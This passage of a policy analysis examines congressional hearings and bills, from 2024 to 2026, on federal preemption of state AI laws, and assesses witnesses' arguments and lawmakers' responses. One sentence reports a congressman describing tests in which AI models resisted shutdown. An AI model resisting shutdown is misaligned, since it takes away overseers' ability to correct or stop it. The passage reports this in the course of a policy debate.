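Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had co-chaired the House task force, asked Richards to imagine a company with one large language model. In his example, one state doesn't require any testing, another requires tests in 27 specific areas, and a third requires tests in 35 areas and detailed disclosures. Lieu asked how the company could cope with 17 states regulating the same model.

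Richards conceded that it would be "very challenging". He said he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal AI law that overrode state law in the normal way, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript.

The difficulty depends on how much the two lists overlap. If the 35 areas include all of the other state's 27, the company can run 35 tests and satisfy both states. If the lists have nothing in common, it has to run 62. With 17 states the number could reach the hundreds, and states might want the same risk measured in different ways. This would waste money and skilled people's time, which is a good argument for one national list. But a company can run any number of tests on the same model.

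Complying gets much harder if states require the model to pass their tests. The strictest state then decides what the whole country can use, unless the company withdraws from that state. If one state required something that another prohibited, no single version of the model could comply with both.

Frazier (2025) made this his main argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very tight pens. Frazier said farmers could build different pens for the pigs they sold in California, but AI companies couldn't afford 50 training runs, which may each last months. "Whereas a pig is a pig," he wrote, a model trained for one state will differ from a model trained for another.

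Frazier is right about laws that dictate training. But a state can require tests or disclosures without forcing anyone to train a second model, and companies can often use filters and instructions to change how a chatbot behaves in one state. Frazier also thinks the Constitution already reserves frontier models for the federal government. That is harder to defend after National Pork Producers Council v. Ross, in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a state law merely because it had large effects elsewhere. Congress clearly can override such laws, and Frazier's argument is stronger as a reason for Congress to do so.

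### What states did for the internet

Richards (2025) called broad preemption "reckless", in the legal sense of ignoring an obvious risk. He said AI would certainly cause harm in ways nobody could yet fully predict, and Congress would be stopping states from responding when those harms emerged. He also doubted that anyone could write a good definition of AI. Companies are adding AI to almost every computer system, so a ban on state AI rules could become a ban on regulating "anything people do using a computer". Companies could also raise preemption as a defence in many lawsuits, which would make cases slower and more expensive even when the defence failed.

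He cited the last thirty years of internet law as evidence. States passed laws that make companies tell people about data breaches, stop employers from demanding workers' social media passwords, and restrict facial recognition without consent. They also passed the country's only comprehensive privacy laws, because Congress never did. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, made the same argument in its statement for the May hearing.

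Richards exaggerated when he said that without state privacy and security laws, people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card numbers. Amazon had been selling books online for eight years before California's breach law took effect, and federal law had limited cardholders' losses from fraud to $50 since the 1970s.

But the breach laws are a problem for Thierer's argument. All 50 states have one, with different deadlines and definitions, and American technology companies have grown enormously while complying with them. Many companies would prefer a single federal law, but the patchwork hasn't done anything like the damage he predicts for AI. His best answer is that a breach law governs what a company does after a breach, while a bias audit or a frontier-model rule can affect the product itself.

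### Chatbot lawsuits and the common law

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued Google and Character.AI's operator, Character Technologies, for negligence and defective design, among other claims. No AI statute gave her the right to sue. She relied mostly on the common law, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. Garcia attended the September hearing, two days after testifying to a Senate panel.

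Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that preemption could end suits like hers. He cited *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 Supreme Court case about a catheter that burst during a man's heart procedure. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for FDA-approved medical devices like this one. The Court held that the state common-law duty to take reasonable care was also a "requirement", so the patient couldn't sue on that basis. Johnson concluded that if Congress preempts state AI laws, it also preempts the common law unless it explicitly says otherwise.

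That is too broad, because the result depends on the wording. The House moratorium applied to "any law or regulation" on AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that similar words in a boating safety law didn't cover common-law claims. The moratorium also exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Garcia's suit would probably have survived, though her opponents would surely have argued that the moratorium barred it.

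Johnson's warning applies better to one of Thierer's own precedents, the medical device clause under which the patient lost in *Riegel*. Thierer quotes part of it in one of his September footnotes. If Congress modeled an AI law on that clause and added federal safety requirements, the law could eliminate the lawsuits that Thierer says would protect people.

Thierer clearly didn't want that, since the common law is part of his case for relying on existing law. In September he told Issa that any moratorium or preemption would exempt state laws on civil rights, fraud, deceptive practices, competition and consumer protection. He added that America had plenty of trial lawyers and that courts should "throw the book at bad actors". Kak answered this kind of argument by saying that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that money can't repair some of the harm.

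Issa offered to protect the common law in the text of any bill. He told the families in the room that a new law should "in no way" stop the lawsuits they might already have. This answers Johnson's objection, but Congress would have to draft it carefully. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag even though the federal car safety law had a clause preserving common-law claims. The Court said the claim conflicted with the aims of a federal safety standard. To keep Issa's promise, Congress would have to rule out that kind of conflict too. Richards still wasn't satisfied and said states should also be free to pass new laws. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026.

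### Building AI and using it

Frazier proposed a simpler division, in which the federal government would regulate how companies develop frontier models and states would regulate how people use them, for example in schools and hospitals. Thierer called this distinction useful, though he said Congress might let states do some things on the development side. Richards made a similar distinction, saying states should lead particularly on the "deployment of AI rather than generation of AI".

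The table compares how the House moratorium, Thierer's September list and Frazier's line would probably affect some of the laws above.

| State law | House moratorium | Thierer's list | Frazier's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| General fraud and civil rights law | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Nevada's ban on AI mental health care | Blocks it | Probably leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
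| Colorado's AI bias law | Blocks it | Overrides most of it | Overrides duties on developers, keeps duties on users |
| California's SB 53 | Blocks it | Overrides it | Overrides it |

Frazier called SB 53 the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen. He liked its disclosure rules and whistleblower protections but wanted Congress to enact them instead.

Frazier's distinction is hard to apply to companion chatbots. A state might require a chatbot to direct a suicidal teenager to a crisis line, which looks like a rule about use because it concerns what happens to a child in that state. But the company may have to change how it trains or designs the chatbot to comply, and Garcia's suit was about defective design. Frazier objected to a California bill on children's AI companions because it told companies to put factual accuracy ahead of a child's preferences. He asked who would decide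 whether Santa was real for a seven-year-old. If Congress adopted his distinction without addressing such cases, courts would spend years deciding which side of it each chatbot law fell on.

### Whether NIST could do the job

Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, agreed with Thierer that Europe had got AI regulation wrong, and she described NIST as widely respected. But she objected that NIST could no longer do the work he wanted to give it, saying that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, had "eviscerated" the agency. She gave no staffing figures, so her evidence at the hearing was thin.

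Thierer had partly anticipated this in his written statement, where he said Congress could give NIST and CAISI more authority and money. They would need both. NIST mainly writes voluntary standards and can't order a company to test a model or delay a release. Thierer wanted to take regulation of frontier models away from the states partly because federal officials know more about them, which is a good reason only if the federal government keeps enough of those experts. If Congress overrode state laws immediately but left NIST's funding and powers for another year, no state or federal safety regulator would oversee developers of the most powerful models in the meantime.

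## How lawmakers responded and what Congress did

Most Republicans who questioned Thierer agreed with him that Congress should limit state AI laws. But by September 2025, members of both parties were saying that Congress would have to replace those laws with something, and it still hasn't agreed on what.

### The September 2025 hearing

Issa had already argued much of Thierer's case in his opening statement, which praised the light regulation of the 1990s and warned of a patchwork of state laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee's transcript. Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican just back from meeting companies in Europe, said rules there were killing small businesses before they could grow, and asked what would happen if America copied them. "You have got it exactly right," Thierer replied, and said Europe had committed "technological suicide". He acknowledged that two of the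 25 largest digital companies were European, which was more careful than his 2024 testimony.

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, asked how Congress could give NIST or CAISI more authority over frontier models, and whether a single body should set the standards. Thierer pointed out that Biden had created CAISI and Trump had kept it under a new name, so it already had support from both parties. That makes it a sensible choice, but he didn't say what new powers it should have.

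Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, used his time for a speech. He mocked his state's government for struggling to get "water to come out of hoses" and said the country needed a federal framework to stop California from setting national AI policy. But he found "decent ideas" in the state's SB 53: incident reporting and transparency about safety plans. He wanted the federal government to pay for more research on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) because the companies don't have enough incentive to do it themselves.

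Kiley wanted federal control for a different reason than Thierer did. He thought AI might cross a threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, after which "we only get one shot" at getting it right. If so, letting 50 states experiment would be dangerous, but so would waiting for evidence of harm, as Thierer preferred.

Another Republican, Ben Cline of Virginia, doubted Thierer's historical argument. He asked a different witness whether Congress should avoid repeating the "mistakes we made in the early days of the internet". He meant the broad legal protections that, in his view, had let platforms get away with copyright infringement and many other harms.

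Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the full committee's senior Democrat, said he was "a quilt person" and liked patchworks. States had passed laws on child labour, minimum wages and pollution before Congress did, and Congress had learned from them. He said it would have made no sense to wipe out those laws before there were federal ones. Raskin was open to a national AI law but thought a moratorium would create a "legislative vacuum".

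Frazier replied that state rules on AI development fail the test set by Justice Louis Brandeis, who described states as laboratories of democracy that could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". This is a good argument if a state rule would hold back American AI. It is less convincing against a rule that requires a company to publish its safety plan, which may inconvenience the company without putting the country at risk.

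Ross suspected that some AI companies wanted preemption because they knew they could "muck up" Congress and end up with no rules at all. This is a strong reason to settle the federal rules before preempting state laws. While states can regulate, companies that want a single national standard have a reason to help Congress write one. They would have much less reason to help if Congress had already overridden the state laws.

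Lofgren agreed with Thierer about Europe, and she had opposed the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. But she thought it was "problematic" to preempt state laws "while we have nothing put together now", and she wanted the House to revive its bipartisan AI task force. Issa, the Republican who had called the hearing, conceded that preemption "without a solution" would not "be well received".

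Lieu noted that Thierer had supported the moratorium and told him, "your approach failed." He said Congress was clearly not going to "preempt with nothing" and asked Thierer what it should regulate.

Thierer said Congress could assign work to NIST and CAISI and could borrow ideas "already percolating at the State level", including in California and New York. He cited the Take It Down Act as proof that Congress could pass targeted rules. That 2025 law bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. He still wanted some preemption of state law, with certain powers reserved to the states.

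This was a better answer than the moratorium, but it specified an agency and a precedent but no duties for frontier developers. It also supported Raskin's case, because if Congress should borrow from California and New York, the states had been doing useful work.

Frazier was more specific and pointed Lieu to a whistleblower bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Seven members questioned Frazier, and four questioned Thierer.

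### Two earlier hearings

The Joint Economic Committee had been much friendlier to Thierer in June 2024. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican worried about the national debt, asked whether growth from AI would "save us". Thierer said that nothing could, but cited a low estimate that AI would add 1.2% a year to GDP. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked him what overregulation would look like and how to stop it from protecting big technology companies.

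Two Democrats also questioned Thierer. Beyer asked how far lawmakers could require companies to explain their models. Klobuchar asked whether he supported the risk-based approach in a bill she had written with John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and admitted that the question was "kind of a softball". Under the bill, the Commerce Department would set standards for AI in critical systems. "Yeah, absolutely," Thierer said, adding that he had written a paper about it.

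Thierer's most radical idea that day was his "learning period moratorium", which he said might also override burdensome state laws. No member takes this up in the transcript Miller published. Howard, the engineering dean who favoured regulation, came closest. She shared Thierer's worry about a patchwork of state laws, saying it was "a problem" that states would keep writing their own rules if Congress passed none, but she wanted new federal rules to fix it.

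Thierer testified to the House Oversight Committee on 5 June 2025, two weeks after the House had passed the moratorium by a single vote as part of Trump's budget bill. The hearing was meant to cover the government's own use of AI. But Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, spent his five minutes asking Thierer to help "the Nation to understand" the moratorium, according to the transcript in the committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

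Higgins said states could still debate, pass and sign AI laws but couldn't enforce them for ten years. Thierer confirmed this and added that the ban covered only AI-specific rules, not general or criminal laws. Both read the text correctly, but being free to pass a law is of little use to a state that can't enforce it.

Other Republicans were angry. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she had voted for the budget bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She asked each witness whether they supported federalism, yes or no. Thierer said yes, but called it a "two-sided coin" of states' rights and interstate commerce. Greene replied that it had only one side. Thierer was closer to the truth, since the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Greene said she would vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in.

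John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, said he had missed the clause too and hoped the Senate would fix it. Andy Biggs of Arizona submitted an article to show that "states can handle AI regulation responsibly". Scott Perry of Pennsylvania, who was more worried about the technology itself, described tests in which AI models had resisted shutdown. He couldn't believe the committee was urging agencies to adopt such systems before anyone had solved the problem.

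Most Democrats ignored Thierer. They wanted to talk about the government data that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had collected, and put most of their questions to Bruce Schneier, a Harvard security expert their party had invited. Schneier called the moratorium "nutty".

Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico was the only Democrat to question Thierer by name. She asked whether he had been directly involved in writing the moratorium. "Not that language," he said, though he had written about moratoria since working with Congress on the Internet Tax Freedom Act in the 1990s. Stansbury then asked what the Commerce Department would buy with the $500 million in the same section of the bill and which companies would benefit, but Thierer didn't know.

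### Nobody asked about funding

No member at these three hearings asked Thierer who funded the R Street Institute. Stansbury came closest, asking who had written the clause and who would profit from it.

In September, Issa entered into the record a letter from Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's political group, on the dangers of 50 separate sets of state rules. Such submissions were routine. He also submitted a letter from the start-up group Engine, and Democrats submitted statements from a civil rights coalition and from an AI company that opposed the moratorium. A Koch-funded scholar argued for much the same thing as the Americans for Prosperity letter that day, but no one mentioned the connection between them.

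The transcript also obscures Thierer's clearest link to Koch money, his past fellowship at Mercatus. It records Issa introducing him as a former fellow of the "Mackinac Center", a Michigan think tank.

### The Senate vote

The moratorium failed because too many Republicans opposed it. Seventeen Republican governors called it "the antithesis of what our founders envisioned", although they praised the rest of the budget bill. Lieu later counted 20 Republican attorneys general and 130 Republican state lawmakers who also opposed it.

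Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried to save the ban by making it a condition of federal funding. States that regulated AI would risk losing a share of a new $500 million fund. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that had exemptions for child safety and for artists' voices and likenesses. She then decided the exemptions were too weak and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on 1 July 2025.

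The 99 votes exaggerate the opposition to preemption in principle, since Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear that he had lost. Still, the vote shows that almost no senator would defend this version in public. Two days later, Greene voted for the final budget bill, which no longer included the moratorium.

### The White House tries again

Republican leaders in the House tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill late in 2025, and failed again. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws.

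A president can't override state law by executive order, so Trump still needed Congress, the courts or cooperative states. In the order, he told his advisers to draft a national framework for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws but leave child safety laws alone. The White House published its recommendations in March 2026, and in them it also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The recommendations were very close to what Thierer and Chilson had been asking for.

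### The bills of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had led the AI task force with Lieu, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that offered three years of preemption in exchange for audits of frontier developers.

Trahan attended the June 2025 Oversight hearing as a guest and told Greene that Democrats had fought the moratorium during a 26-hour committee session. If she could accept three years of preemption in return for audits, at least some Democrats objected mainly to getting nothing in exchange.

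But the trade didn't hold. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws. They are Trahan's own revised FRONTIER Act; the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The table compares them with the earlier attempts.

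| Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Stops enforcement of most of them for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Preempts for three years | Audits of frontier developers | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Leaves stronger laws in place | A regulator that can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Not law |
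| MONITOR Act | Leaves stronger laws in place | A regulator, and approval before an advanced model's release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Leaves stronger laws in place | A regulator, with government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

All three later proposals would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which Thierer and Chilson had argued against for years. The MONITOR Act would also introduce licensing in the ordinary sense. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, whereas Chilson had asked Congress to limit developers' liability when users misuse their models.

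None of these proposals is close to certain to pass. Republicans control both chambers, and Transformer mentions a Republican backer only for the SAFE AI Act. Most of that draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The bills have moved away from the two scholars' positions, but Congress has not passed a licensing law or created an AI agency.

When Chilson discussed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act at the 30 June 2026 hearing, its sponsor had not yet formally introduced it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats list ten bills for that day, and it is one of six without the number a bill receives when it is introduced. It would still have needed a committee vote and passage by both chambers. It would also be a much smaller step for Congress than preemption, since it supports American open models without taking any power from the states.

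### Did the testimony change anything?

The moratorium is the strongest evidence of Thierer's influence. He proposed one to Congress in June 2024, and the House passed one eleven months later. Higgins then relied on him to explain it to the public.

The House didn't copy Thierer's version of the moratorium, which would have also paused new federal rules, and he denied under oath that he had written the House's text. Others also wanted relief from state laws, including OpenAI, which had asked the White House for it in March 2025. Thierer probably helped make a moratorium seem like a normal idea with respectable precedents, but the hearing records don't show that the House acted because of him.

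Agreement at a hearing is even weaker evidence that testimony influenced lawmakers. Issa and Fitzgerald stated their views before Thierer answered, and the majority had chosen him as a witness. The title of Issa's hearing, "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?", suggests that Issa already had a view before the testimony.

Thierer sometimes supported ideas that members already had. When Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican chairing the June 2025 hearing, asked what single step would most help the government use AI, he named her own AI Training Extension Act, which she had reintroduced that day. "I love that," she said. His paper on Klobuchar's bill similarly responded to a proposal she had already written.

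Issa sent him written questions after the September hearing, and two Republicans on the Oversight Committee, Paul Gosar and Nick Langworthy, did the same after the June hearing. This shows that he had access to lawmakers. But at the end of the September hearing, the only bill Issa said he was looking to advance dealt with deepfakes and digital likenesses, not preemption.
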